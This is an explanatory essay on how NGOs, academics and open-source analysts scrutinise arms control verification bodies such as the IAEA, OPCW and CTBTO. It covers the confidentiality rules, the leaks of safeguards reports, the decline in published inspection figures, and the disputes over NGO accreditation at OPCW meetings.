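# Civil society and independent experts as outside watchdogs of arms control verification bodies

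## What is a verification body, and what would it mean to check one from outside?

Arms control treaties limit or ban particular weapons, and the states that join them want some assurance that the others comply. Governments monitor each other with satellites and intelligence services. For several treaties, they have also created a verification body, an international organisation that checks compliance. Its permanent staff, including inspectors and analysts, make up the secretariat, which takes direction from a governing body of member states.

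A verification body's finding can bring a government before the UN Security Council or clear it of suspicion, and its inspectors enter places that almost nobody else may see. Member states supervise this work, but many are also under inspection, and all have interests in what the inspectors find. That leaves room for an outside watchdog, which is a person or organisation that scrutinises a verification body and belongs neither to it nor to a government. Seismologists, lawyers, satellite-image analysts and small research institutes do this in nuclear and chemical arms control. Anyone who proposes an international authority to monitor the chips and data centres used for advanced AI will have to decide whether it should have watchdogs too.

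### Three bodies and the route of a finding

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. Its main verification task comes from the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. These are the accounting, inspection and monitoring measures the IAEA uses to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check the declaration using visits, samples, seals and cameras. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces how this system grew.

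Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out how the agency handles non-compliance. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General through the deputy who runs safeguards. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, and the Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred. If it has, the Board calls on the state to remedy it and informs all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does nothing, the Board may suspend or end the IAEA's assistance to it (Fisher, 2023). The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted only six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to June 2022.

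The inspectors answer to the Director General, who answers to the Board. The Board reappointed Rafael Grossi as Director General in March 2023, according to *IAEA Board of Governors* (2024), a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. A General Conference of all members meets every year.

Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the route as automatic "in theory", but in practice people make choices along it. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) noted that the Board's rules of procedure leave the Director General largely free to decide what to report at or before a meeting. Events can also interrupt inspections, where the route begins. After military attacks on Iran in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) told its Board, it had decided by the end of that month to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons. By 19 November, the Director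 General told the Board, inspectors had returned and had visited many of the facilities that the attacks had spared, though full inspection had not resumed.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does comparable work for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. States declare certain chemicals and plants, including commercial ones, and the OPCW's Technical Secretariat carries out inspections. When its staff doubt a state's compliance, they raise the matter with that state. Unresolved doubts go to the Executive Council, made up of 41 member states serving two-year terms. The Council can recommend action to the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a seat. A problem may therefore go through much private consultation before the other governments hear of it.

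A third body, the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO Preparatory Commission), monitors the world for nuclear explosions. It has about 270 staff, who are building and running a network of 337 monitoring facilities, according to NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*. The staff work under an Executive Secretary and answer to a plenary of all the states that have signed the treaty. The commission has remained "preparatory" since 1996 because the treaty takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it. By NTI's count, nine have not, including China, Russia and the United States. A "finding" means less here than at the IAEA, because the data centre in Vienna processes the signals and reports on them, but member governments judge for themselves whether somebody has tested a bomb.

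### Watching states and watching the verifier

Much of the writing on citizens and arms control concerns societal verification, in which citizens and NGOs watch whether *states* comply with a treaty. The term comes from Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project and later co-founded the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. His chapter *Societal Verification* (1993), written for a book on a world without nuclear weapons, argues that inspection and instruments that catch 90 to 95 per cent of cheating are good enough for most weapons, but not for a treaty that abolishes nuclear ones, since a government that hid even a few bombs could blackmail everyone else. Rotblat wanted citizens to detect what these methods missed. The treaty would oblige each state to pass laws that made reporting a violation to an international authority both a right and a duty. Scientists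 would keep a register of their colleagues and note when someone with relevant skills changed jobs or stopped publishing.

*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces the idea, which is older than its name, to a 1946 essay by the physicist Leo Szilard. He later suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars for informants, paid by the accused government. Rotblat's evidence that people would inform was a 1958 opinion poll in six countries. Respondents in all six clearly favoured a duty to report secret bomb-making, and at least half said they would do it themselves. Among scientists and engineers the figure was 84 per cent, against 69 per cent for everyone else. This is weak evidence, because all six countries were democracies and answering a pollster carries no risk. Governments have not adopted the idea either. Supporters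 proposed a "Rotblat clause" for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but the negotiators left it out.

In Rotblat's scheme, citizens give information to the international authority, and he mostly assumes that the authority will use it well. An outside watchdog drops that assumption and asks whether the inspectors used sound methods, whether the secretariat reported what they found, and whether the governing body followed its own rules. Answering these questions also takes different evidence. A photograph of an undeclared reactor is evidence against the state that built it, but to fault the IAEA, one would also need to know what its staff had seen, when they saw it, and what they were entitled to ask for.

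The same organisation can watch both states and the bodies that verify their compliance. The Arms Control Association, an American NGO, watches states by keeping a public timeline of nuclear testing. Its article on non-compliance reporting sets out what the IAEA's secretariat and its head would need to do to handle Iran's case impartially. Individuals also do both, sometimes in a single article. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, a commentary from 2009, began with Iran's late delivery of design information for a planned reactor. It then argued that the IAEA's Board had to tell the Security Council, because the Statute uses "shall" rather than "may".

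The two jobs can conflict, though. A group that has warned about one country's programme for years may be slow to notice when inspectors treat that country unfairly.

### What an outsider might expose

The failure that worries most people is a missed violation, and Iraq is the standard case. Its undeclared nuclear work went on for years before inspectors discovered it in the early 1990s. But as Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian point out, most of that work fell outside the IAEA's standard inspections, which covered what Iraq had declared. An outsider has to work out whether the staff did their job badly or governments had given them too small a job, because the first problem calls for better inspectors and the second for a wider mandate.

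A verification body can also accuse a state wrongly, or on grounds it has no right to use. Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (2012) made such a charge about the Director General's August 2012 report on Iran. The dispute was over which legal standards the IAEA may hold a state to, so new measurements would not have settled it. The best-known false accusation in the field, the claim in the early 2000s that Iraq was pursuing nuclear weapons, came from the American and British governments rather than a verification body. It led many independent analysts to take up this work.

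Unequal treatment is harder to establish. In 2011 the IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, gave the Board an extensive overview of North Korea's nuclear programme. The Carnegie Endowment reported that some observers took remarks by Iran's ambassador to mean that his decision to do so was irregular and served a hidden agenda. But the rules give the Director General so much discretion that he can report more fully on one country than on another without breaking them. A critic would need to find two similar cases that the secretariat handled differently. The critic would also have to set aside the inequality in the NPT itself, which requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities.

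Inspectors could also misuse their access. A competitor might want notes from a chemical plant, and an air force might want the layout of a nuclear site. Governments and firms take this danger seriously. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention includes the protection of a facility's confidential information in its guidance on inspections, and the OPCW has separate offices for confidentiality and internal oversight. Outsiders would struggle to detect such abuse, because both the inspector who passed on a secret and the recipient would want to keep quiet.

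### What accountability requires

Exposing a failure is only part of holding somebody to account. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, the political scientists Grant and Keohane (2005) define accountability as a relationship in which some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. Those who judge also need information about the others' conduct. Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability from checks and balances, such as a veto, because accountability operates after the fact, although the prospect of a sanction may restrain people beforehand.

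Grant and Keohane describe two views of who has the right to judge those who hold power. Under "delegation" the right belongs to those who handed over the power, and under "participation" it belongs to those affected by its use. The case for delegation is easy to make for verification bodies, because member states created them, pay for them and choose their heads. Participation is harder to apply worldwide. Grant and Keohane remark that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at OPEC. Nearly everyone alive has a stake in whether nuclear safeguards work, and no institution exists through which they could all act.

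This is why outside watchdogs usually have only half of what accountability requires. They can judge a verification body against its treaties, gather some information within the limits of secrecy, and publish their conclusions. But they can't impose consequences. Only member states can replace a Director General, cut a budget or rewrite a mandate, and outsiders have no court where they can contest a safeguards finding. Grant and Keohane think multilateral organisations are generally more accountable than their critics suppose. The problem, in their view, is that these organisations answer mainly to powerful states.

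NGOs have an accountability problem too. Grant and Keohane write that NGOs' power usually consists of supplying information and shaping opinion, and that no defined public has authorised them to use it. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that Shell's Brent Spar installation in the North Sea held 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly hurt Shell before Greenpeace admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent certification body later broadly confirmed Shell's figure. An NGO that raises too many false alarms loses its audience and, because it has no formal power, nearly all its influence.

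McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) used the image of an alarm in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* to explain why the US Congress seemed to spend so little effort supervising federal agencies. They distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators look for misconduct themselves, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which legislators set up procedures for citizens and interest groups to complain and then respond to their complaints. Fire alarm oversight takes legislators less effort, and a legislature that seems inactive may be relying on it while keeping control of its agencies. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still uses both terms and gives them a section in its oversight manual.

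The scheme fits verification bodies fairly well. A governing body that reads the secretariat's reports and questions its head is on patrol. Patrols take effort, and each of the 35 governments on a board has some reason to leave that effort to the others, so there will probably be too few patrols, which strengthens the case for alarms. Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, agrees that alarms can deter an agency from drifting, but sees a weakness in the fact that the people who raise them are by definition affected by the agency's decisions. In arms control, the party with the strongest motive to complain is a state that inspectors have just accused. A specialist with less at stake is more believable, if one exists. Seifter (2018) found that American state agencies often escape the civil-society scrutiny that federal agencies receive, because they are less open and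 fewer watchdog groups and reporters follow them. A technical organisation in Vienna or The Hague could easily be in the same position.

Grant and Keohane insist that transparency without sanctions is not enough. An outsider who proves that a secretariat made a mistake still needs a government willing to raise it. But outsiders can directly damage a verification body's reputation, which may matter more here than in most fields because the body produces findings that other people have to believe.

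### Four kinds of watchdog

Specialist NGOs such as the Vienna Center and VERTIC in London follow one or more of these bodies year after year. They know the subject well partly because they are close to it. Austria's foreign ministry co-founded the Vienna Center, and Switzerland's government paid for the center's 2026 study of verification. Laura Rockwood, who co-wrote the study, used to work in the IAEA's legal office, where she was the main author of its model agreement for wider inspections. Ties like these make a group less of an outsider, though they don't make its work wrong.

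Academics and other independent scientists bring methods that they can test and publish. Organisations that hold secrets sometimes invite them to review their work. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, invited a working group of British Pugwash to review a decade of the ministry's research on how to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons. This was a government's programme, not an international body's, but the review shows that independent scrutiny can coexist with secret work.

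Open-source analysts draw conclusions from lawfully available material such as commercial satellite images, public records, videos and open seismic data. The Federation of American Scientists had such a programme in the 1990s, when commercial satellite images first went on sale. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian observe that most of these analysts work in the United States and Western Europe and tend to look at the countries that worry governments there. Other scholars have called this habit the "selective gaze". If so, the analysts are better placed to catch a violation in Iran that a verification body missed than to notice that the body treated Iran unequally. Both the IAEA and the CTBTO have also pushed back against their work.

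Accredited observers are NGOs permitted to attend treaty meetings but not to vote. Many come from the specialist groups and universities already described. They can watch meetings of the full membership, such as the IAEA's General Conference and the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties. The smaller bodies that deal with reports of non-compliance, the IAEA's Board of Governors and the OPCW's Executive Council, meet in private.

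## What may outsiders read about a verification body's work?

Governing bodies discuss suspected violations in private, so outsiders who want to check their work or the inspectors' work depend mostly on documents, and the treaties restrict many of those too. The dispute is over how much must stay secret beyond details like the layout of a uranium plant, which few campaigners for openness want published.

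### The duty to keep secrets

States that accept full IAEA safeguards under the NPT sign an agreement based on a standard text, INFCIRC/153. Article 5 of that text obliges the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" that it learns through its work. The next clause goes much further and bars the agency from giving any state, organisation or person "any information obtained by it" in carrying out the agreement, except for what the Board and certain staff need to do their jobs. The agency may publish summaries about nuclear material only if the Board decides to and "the States directly concerned agree".

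In 1997 the Board endorsed more detailed rules. A state may ask the agency to classify a document as confidential, and the agency can't then declassify it without that state's consent. Iran described the rules this way in a letter of complaint, which the agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Staff remain bound to secrecy after they leave.

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, covers both commercial and military plants. Under the annex, the organisation may require "only the minimum amount of information and data necessary" for its work. During an inspection, the host may point out equipment, papers or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection's purpose. Under OPCW (2008) guidance, national officials should judge whether an item is sensitive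 by how much damage its disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give somebody. This includes damage to the OPCW itself, so an official could classify a record because it would embarrass the organisation, though the drafters may not have had that in mind.

The CTBTO Preparatory Commission has fewer industrial secrets to protect, because its stations record signals from a distance, but it restricts its data too. Governments receive and analyse the data through national centres, often at an earthquake institute, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. Each government nominates the people who may log in to the commission's *Secure Web Portal*. Other scientists must submit a research proposal and, if the CTBTO approves it, sign a confidentiality contract. They then get only the data their study needs. Organisations that the commission's staff hire for scientific studies can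 use the data to improve the monitoring system. Under the CTBTO (2022) policy, they don't get the data centre's products on "specific verification cases", such as its special analysis of a suspicious explosion.

### An unpublished policy on publication

In April 2015 the National Security Archive, an American research group that collects and publishes government records, released McIntosh and Burr's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*. It reported that the IAEA's Board met five times a year behind closed doors and published no minutes. Around each meeting, outsiders got the Director General's opening statement, a press conference and a closing press release.

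According to an IAEA official who spoke to the investigators, the Board decided in 1996 that "most Board documents should be derestricted after two years" (made public) and then made available on request. But the Board never published this decision, so outsiders could not tell which documents "most" covered.

McIntosh and Burr obtained the secretariat's eight-page proposal for the policy, dated February 1996, from a source outside the agency. The staff admitted in it that the agency had never defined its two labels, "RESTRICTED Distr." and "For official use only". They proposed to release Board papers two years after the year of issue, so that papers from 1994 would become public on 1 January 1997. They made broad exceptions for the annual Safeguards Implementation Report, papers on the Board's closed deliberations, anything with a legal obstacle to its distribution, and "any other documents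 specified by the Board". The Board could release these later if it decided that the reasons for secrecy no longer applied. The policy the Board adopted may differ from the proposal, but if the Board kept these exceptions, it withheld the papers that a watchdog would most want to read.

By 2015 the Board had released very few documents under the policy. People who had worked with the IAEA blamed a cautious secretariat, a lack of staff, and worries that the public would misunderstand technical material. They also pointed out that member states could ask the agency to keep information about them confidential. In November 2014 the investigators asked the agency whether it had a disclosure policy. Four months later an official replied that the question had gone to a committee.

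The agency also restricted historians' access. It limited each researcher to five consecutive days a month in its Vienna archive and kept its safeguards department's records closed, however old they were. Some researchers used national archives instead, because the agency sends Board papers to all its member governments and can't control what they do with them. McIntosh and Burr posted the records of two Board meetings, one from 1958 held in the British archives and one from 1969 held in the American archives.

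They also posted an American telegram from December 1976 that reproduced the IAEA's interim report on an inspection in Taiwan. Cameras at a research reactor had failed, and the agency had replaced them with closed-circuit television. To make up for the missing pictures, inspectors had to take extensive radiation measurements of the used fuel and check that the operators had run the reactor as they claimed. Inspectors later detected irregular activities at the reactor, which eventually closed. Outsiders can use a document like this to judge how well an inspection went, but this one came from an American archive rather than the agency's.

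### The Safeguards Implementation Report and the 2013 leak

The IAEA does not publish most of its Safeguards Implementation Report, which is the closest thing it has to a regular public account of its inspections. Hibbs (2013) explains in *Safeguards in the Spotlight* that the report has two parts. The first gives the agency's conclusions about states' compliance. The second evaluates how well the system worked, which depends on both the states and the IAEA's safeguards department. After the Board's June meeting, the agency publishes the statement of conclusions with some background and a summary, and only member states get the rest.

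The IAEA has continued to publish only part of its safeguards report despite the National Security Archive's criticism. Joyner posted the full report for 2017 on the blog Arms Control Law (*2017 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report*, 2018), but he got it from a source in Vienna who wanted more transparency. The agency again put only the public part of its report for 2024 on its website, according to *IAEA's Report for 2024 on Safeguards in Iran* (2025).

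The best-known leak came in June 2013. Within a day of the start of the Board's meeting, somebody gave reporters the full report for 2012, and Bloomberg and Reuters wrote about it that week. Both highlighted a sentence saying that the agency had been unable to get timely answers to its questions from 71 states. On Twitter this became "Nearly half of nations not complying with demands". Other users noticed that inspectors had spent 1,356 calendar days in Iran and 180 in France, and some took the report's figures as proof of bias against Iran. The comparison was poor because France has nuclear weapons and the NPT's safeguards duty doesn't apply to it.

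Hibbs, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thought that most of the commentary had confused compliance with performance. A late reply shows that the system is working badly, and the number of days spent in a country shows how much inspecting the agency did, but neither shows that a state is cheating. He found that nearly all the states that were often late were developing countries with few declared nuclear activities. He admitted that he had added to the confusion by telling Reuters that states "are always trying to see what they can get away with".

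A second reader, Goldschmidt (2013), was more worried. *Serious Deficiencies Exposed by Latest IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* lists states that reported late or not at all. Twenty-two states with an Additional Protocol, the agreement that gives inspectors wider access, had sent none of the declarations it required that year. Brazil had sent more than 180 accounting reports over forty days late, 18 per cent of all the reports it owed. Thailand had been that late with 81 per cent of its reports, and Syria with both of the reports it owed.

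Goldschmidt considered obstruction of inspectors a more serious problem than lateness. According to the leaked report, several states had delayed inspectors, limited what they could do, or refused to let them take environmental samples (such as swabs, which can reveal traces of nuclear work). He pointed out that inspectors had met such obstacles in North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria, all of which the IAEA later found in non-compliance. The agency's glossary lists obstruction of inspectors as non-compliance, so Hibbs's line between compliance and performance is less clear for a refused sample than for a late form. However, the secretariat hadn't named the states that obstructed its inspectors, so even someone with the full report couldn't pursue the matter. Goldschmidt wanted the secretariat to name those that had done so deliberately and without good reason.

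### The figures that disappeared

Publishing the whole report would now reveal less about the inspectors than it once would have. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, compared three editions in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (2017). In the report for 2000, he writes, the secretariat told governments how often inspectors had met two goals. Inspectors met the *quantity* goal if they had done enough checks to conclude that nobody had diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material, roughly enough for a bomb, over an accounting period of about a year. They met the *timeliness* goal if they had checked often enough during the year to rule out a sudden diversion.

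Missing a goal means that inspectors did less checking than the agency's own criteria required, perhaps because equipment failed or an operator hindered them. It isn't evidence of diversion. In 2000, inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 88 per cent of the 276 facilities holding material that could go into a bomb without further enrichment or transmutation, and the timeliness goal at 85 per cent.

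By 2010 the secretariat had merged the two goals into a single count of facilities where inspectors met their "objectives". In the report for 2015 it gave no results at all, only the amount of inspecting. Its figures for uranium enrichment plants show the difference:

| Report for | Plants | Result | Inspection effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 9 under safeguards | Quantity goal met at 6, timeliness goal at 8 | Not in Heinonen's extract |
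| 2010 | 6 evaluated | Objectives met at 5 | 67 inspections, 333 person-days |
| 2015 | 5 evaluated | None given | 81 inspections, 567 person-days |

The rows cover different sets of states. In the later reports the secretariat divided states by type of agreement, and the 2010 and 2015 rows include only those where it had wide access and had found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. Still, readers of the 2000 report could see that inspectors had fallen short at a third of enrichment plants and ask why, whereas the 2015 report shows only how much work inspectors did.

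Heinonen accepts part of the agency's reason for the change. The agency had moved from one checklist for every facility to an approach that looks at a state as a whole, and the old tables fitted the new method badly. But he writes that the guidelines still set minimum goals for facilities and states, so the secretariat could have kept reporting whether inspectors met them.

### Which secrets does the case for secrecy cover?

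Laura Rockwood, the former IAEA lawyer, has argued for years that the agency should release the report. She told a meeting in Washington in 2015 that the secretariat had proposed this to the Board many times, which suggests that member states are the obstacle. Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019), in *IAEA Safeguards*, maintain that the report contains nothing "safeguards sensitive" and that the Board could decide to publish it. They also want the secretariat to include more about its own performance, since publishing the report as it stands would not restore the figures that Heinonen misses. They expect publication to be difficult in the near term.

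The agency reportedly used to produce a technical companion to the report, with statistics on facilities and materials, and gave it to any diplomatic mission that asked. Few asked, and the agency discontinued it. This is a small sign that governments don't monitor the agency's work very closely.

The opposing case comes from states that undergo inspection. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties represents a large bloc of mostly developing countries. In *Safeguards* (2019), a paper for a meeting on the NPT, it complains of leaks and insists that the agency share confidential safeguards information only with those the agency has authorised. The group points out that no other organisation receives such sensitive information about its members' nuclear facilities. In its letter, Iran adds the practical argument that verification works only if states trust the agency to keep what they show it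 confidential.

The argument for confidentiality is convincing for facility secrets. A government that expects the design of its plant to appear in a newspaper will show inspectors as little as the agreement allows. Iran told the IAEA in 2005 that it feared armed attacks on its nuclear sites. The attacks of June 2025 made that fear look reasonable, though they don't show that an IAEA report helped anyone plan them.

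The argument doesn't extend easily to the share of inspection goals that the agency met, because that figure describes the agency's work and reveals nothing about a facility's design. In 2000 the secretariat analysed each failure for member governments without naming the facility or the country. Leaving out names protects less when there are few facilities. Inspectors missed their goals at one of only four reprocessing plants that year, and specialists could probably have guessed which. Every member government already receives the report, including any that plans to cheat and wants to know where inspections are weak, so the restriction mainly keeps the information from the public.

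A state's record of late reports and refused samples is arguably "information obtained" through safeguards, which Article 5 protects, though it isn't an industrial secret. States may also cooperate less if their records are published. Goldschmidt expects instead that naming the worst offenders would push them to improve. There is little evidence either way, because the IAEA hasn't tried it.

Some officials also fear that the public will misread technical reports, and there were examples of this in 2013. But most of the people who misunderstood the report that year had seen only news stories or other people's tweets about it. Hibbs and Goldschmidt could correct them because they had read the report.

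### How reports on Iran get out

The Director General also writes separate reports to the Board on Iran, and these reach the public much faster. One from 19 February 2015 leaked to the media within weeks. McIntosh and Burr recount that a member state asked during the Board's March meeting for the report to be derestricted, and the agency released it on 4 March.

Iran has objected to this pattern since at least 2005, when it complained that Western media always had the reports before the Board met. In its 2021 letter it blamed GovAtom, the website through which the agency sends documents to governments. Iran said more than 1,000 people had access, including some who had left their countries' missions. It wanted the agency to stamp the reports "confidential" and set up a commission on confidentiality like the OPCW's. It also asked for an investigation of Heinonen, whom it accused of breaking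 his duty of secrecy after he left the agency.

Iran's main legal claim was that the Board can't publish the reports without Iran's consent. Iran also argued that Article 5 allows only "summarized information", whereas the reports listed nuclear material down to the gram and described how facilities were built. Iran has a fair case if the clause is read literally, but accepting it would let a government under suspicion veto publication of the evidence against it.

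The reports have continued to get out early. In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment of Iran's unresolved safeguards questions, and the Director General delivered it in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May. By 6 June the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American group that studies nuclear programmes, had published an analysis of it that urged the Board to find Iran in non-compliance and refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Board was not due to meet until 9 June and had not yet considered releasing the report, so it had presumably leaked.

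Outsiders can read a great deal about the IAEA's inspections in Iran, often before the Board has discussed them, but very little about how inspectors deal with most other countries. Anyone who suspects the agency of treating Iran unfairly needs information about both to make the comparison. In 2013, the people who accused it of bias took their figures from the leaked Safeguards Implementation Report.

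## What can NGOs see and say at treaty meetings?

NGOs that can't read inspectors' reports might still learn something by attending meetings with the governments that can. Since the smaller governing bodies meet in private, NGOs can usually attend only the annual meeting of all members. The records of one such meeting, the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties in The Hague, are detailed enough to trace an NGO's participation from applying to attend to addressing the delegates.

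NGOs have attended meetings of the Chemical Weapons Convention's members since the treaty took effect in 1997, but for years only ten to fifteen NGO representatives came. Paul Walker blamed "discriminatory practices" in *NGO Statement on Civil Society Participation and Transparency* (Walker, 2024). He chairs the CWC Coalition, an umbrella group that NGO representatives decided to form in 2009. According to Walker, NGOs first addressed the full membership in April 2013, at the third Review Conference, a special session that governments hold about every five years. The same conference adopted the guidelines that still govern NGO attendance.

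### How an NGO gets in

The OPCW web page *Non-Governmental Organisations* sets out how NGOs could apply for the November 2025 session. Each NGO had to apply by 3 August and show activities or publications from the previous twelve months that related to the convention. It could name up to five representatives.

The OPCW's secretariat checks that each application form is complete and that the NGO exists. According to *Consultations on Engagement with Civil Society* (Brenes Castro and Schieb, 2024), it then draws up three lists: applicants accredited before, new applicants and applicants rejected before. The secretariat leaves it to the General Committee, a group of delegates from every region that also handles the Conference's agenda, to judge whether an NGO deserves a place. Governments go through the lists and raise any objections, and the committee recommends whom to admit. The Conference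 approves the final list on its opening day, after the NGOs on it have already travelled.

The 2013 guidelines, as quoted in the CWC Coalition's *Joint Statement on the Role of NGOs in Advancing the CWC*, set two conditions. An NGO's work must be "demonstrably relevant to the object and purpose of the Convention", and the NGO must have either an earlier approval or a recommendation from the General Committee. The coalition argues that the committee therefore can't reject a relevant NGO because some members dislike its opinions. This is hard to reconcile with the second condition, because a new applicant has no earlier approval and so needs the committee's recommendation. The coalition partly concedes this when it says that the rejected groups seem to meet the criteria "that can be controlled by the applicant NGO".

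An accredited NGO may attend plenary sessions, hold side events and exhibitions, and submit statements for the OPCW's website. NGOs also share one hour of speaking time, and the CWC Coalition coordinates the list of speakers. The OPCW webcasts the Conference, and anyone can watch without registering. A rejected group can still follow the public debate, but it cannot speak, hold an event, or talk to delegates in the corridors.

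### What an objection does

Arnoldo Brenes Castro and Thomas Schieb, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Germany, found that governments have no consistent way of objecting to an NGO's admission. Some send the secretariat a diplomatic note or an email. Others ask their region's vice-chair to raise the matter in the General Committee, so a government can object without sitting on the committee. Objecting governments don't always give a reason. The minutes often name the objector, but not always, and the NGO learns only whether it was admitted.

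The ambassadors don't say how many objections are enough to keep an NGO out, but the number seems to be small. In May 2023, at the fifth Review Conference, 52 states protested that a "very small minority" was blocking NGOs with a record of relevant work. Their protest, the OPCW's *Joint Statement Concerning Cooperation with Non-Governmental Organisations*, asked for a review of the guidelines in light of international practice. Most of the signatories were European and none was African, so the protest did not come from the membership as a whole.

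Some governments argue that a state has a sovereign right to object to an NGO's application, and that no legal rule obliges it to identify itself or give its reasons. According to the ambassadors, some also held that an objection in itself implies that the NGO's work isn't relevant to the convention. On that reading, no NGO could pass the relevance test if any government objected.

The argument from sovereignty is better. Governments created the OPCW, and one of them may know something about an applicant that it can't safely reveal, for example that the group is a front for somebody buying chemicals. That would be a reason to keep the grounds for an objection secret, but it is a much weaker reason to hide the objector's identity from the other member states, which have to approve the list.

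### Who stays outside

The best-known case is the White Helmets, volunteer rescuers in Syria. In a statement welcoming a protest that Canada had presented on behalf of 52 states, they wrote that they had responded to more than 50 chemical attacks and given the OPCW more than 100 samples, and that many of their workers had testified to its investigators. They said Russia and the Syrian government of the time had blocked them, and called the refusal "a purely political act".

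This account comes from a party to the conflict, and the secrecy around objections makes it difficult to check. In the Douma case, Syria's government also disputed findings that relied on such evidence. Still, it is hard to see how a group whose samples the inspectors accept could fail a test of relevance to the convention.

Governments seem to apply the relevance test generously to groups that offend nobody. The OPCW's *Attendance and Participation by Non-Governmental Organisations at the Thirtieth Session* (2025) lists the 132 NGOs approved for November 2025, with profiles they wrote themselves. Sedarvp Ghana, a youth-led development group, states that it is "not directly involved in chemical disarmament". The Africa Climate and Environment Foundation describes its direct work on chemical weapons as still "in development". Both may still have something to offer, and the foundation does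 teach young people about toxic chemicals.

Neither the White Helmets nor the Syrian Network for Human Rights, which documents abuses in Syria, is on that list. The list names only approved groups, so their absence doesn't show that they applied and were refused. Walker said in November 2024 that governments had kept out more than a dozen NGOs for unknown reasons, and that no NGO from Syria or Israel had ever been approved. The 2025 list does include the Syrian Environment Protection Society, which started in Syria but now gives an address in Sydney.

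### Ten rounds of talks

After the protests of May 2023, Germany proposed talks on how the OPCW deals with civil society. It led them with Ecuador and, from the start of 2024, with Costa Rica. Governments met ten times between September 2023 and November 2024, five of them on accreditation. Brenes Castro and Schieb proposed three changes.

The first was a timetable for handling NGO applications, which every government accepted. The General Committee had sometimes decided on applications only a week before the Conference, too late for many people to get a visa. Under the new timetable, applications open five months before the session and close 16 weeks before it. Governments have at least six weeks to consider the list, and the committee finishes at least eight weeks before the session. The secretariat then has two days to tell the NGOs.

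The second change concerned how governments communicate objections. The third would have spared accredited NGOs the yearly review. The 2013 guidelines seem to allow this already, since they refer to approving an NGO for one session "and for accreditation to its future sessions". In practice, every NGO reapplies each year and governments vet it again. The ambassadors suggested a full review every five years, and some governments offered three as a compromise. Others insisted on checking each group before each session. A possible side effect of the yearly check is that an NGO planning to criticise a government knows that the same government will see its next application.

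On 1 November 2024 the ambassadors circulated the text under a silence procedure, which meant that it would pass unless somebody objected by 6 November. Two governments sent counterproposals on the second and third changes before the deadline, and both changes failed. The ambassadors' report doesn't name the two governments. Because decisions required consensus, their objections preserved the system that lets a few governments block NGOs anonymously.

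The ambassadors then published their own preferences "in their personal capacity". They wanted a government to object in a written note that identifies the NGO, the objecting state and the reason, and the minutes to record the objection. A government that could not give its reason, because of security or something else, should say so. The proposal would meet the strongest argument for secrecy, but it would inform only governments. Brenes Castro and Schieb thought that rejected NGOs should also be entitled to know the reasons, but advised keeping the current practice for now.

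### November 2025 and November 2026

The timetable appears to have been in use by 2025. Applications were due on 3 August, 16 weeks before the session opened on 24 November, and the OPCW told applicants to expect an answer by late September or early October. Walker reported in 2024 that most previously approved NGOs were getting answers in time to arrange travel.

The argument over objections continued at the 2025 session, where Roul and Sharma (2025), in *NGO Statement on Improving Interactions between Civil Society and the OPCW*, said that political considerations had led to the exclusion of several credible organisations. They asked for decisions based on criteria. When the next session opened on 23 November 2026, TASS, the Russian state news agency, covered the budget and the coming election to the Executive Council but didn't mention NGOs, so its report doesn't show whether governments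 had returned to the two failed proposals.

### Who comes

Cost probably keeps out more groups than objections do. Travel and hotels in The Hague are expensive, and the OPCW offers only limited help to NGOs from poorer countries. Sharma (2024), in *Strengthening the Chemical Weapons Convention through Improved Civil Society Participation*, calls cost a major reason some accredited groups never attend. She also cites OPCW data showing that most of the NGOs accredited between 1997 and 2023 came from six states.

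A survey that the secretariat ran in February 2024 found a similar imbalance. Of the fifty civil society actors that responded, 40 per cent were in the OPCW's group of Western European and other states, 36 per cent in Asia and 24 per cent in Africa. Nobody answered from Eastern Europe or Latin America and the Caribbean. The ambassadors acknowledge that the survey wasn't representative, but its results fit the longer record. Respondents raised visas and funding as well as accreditation.

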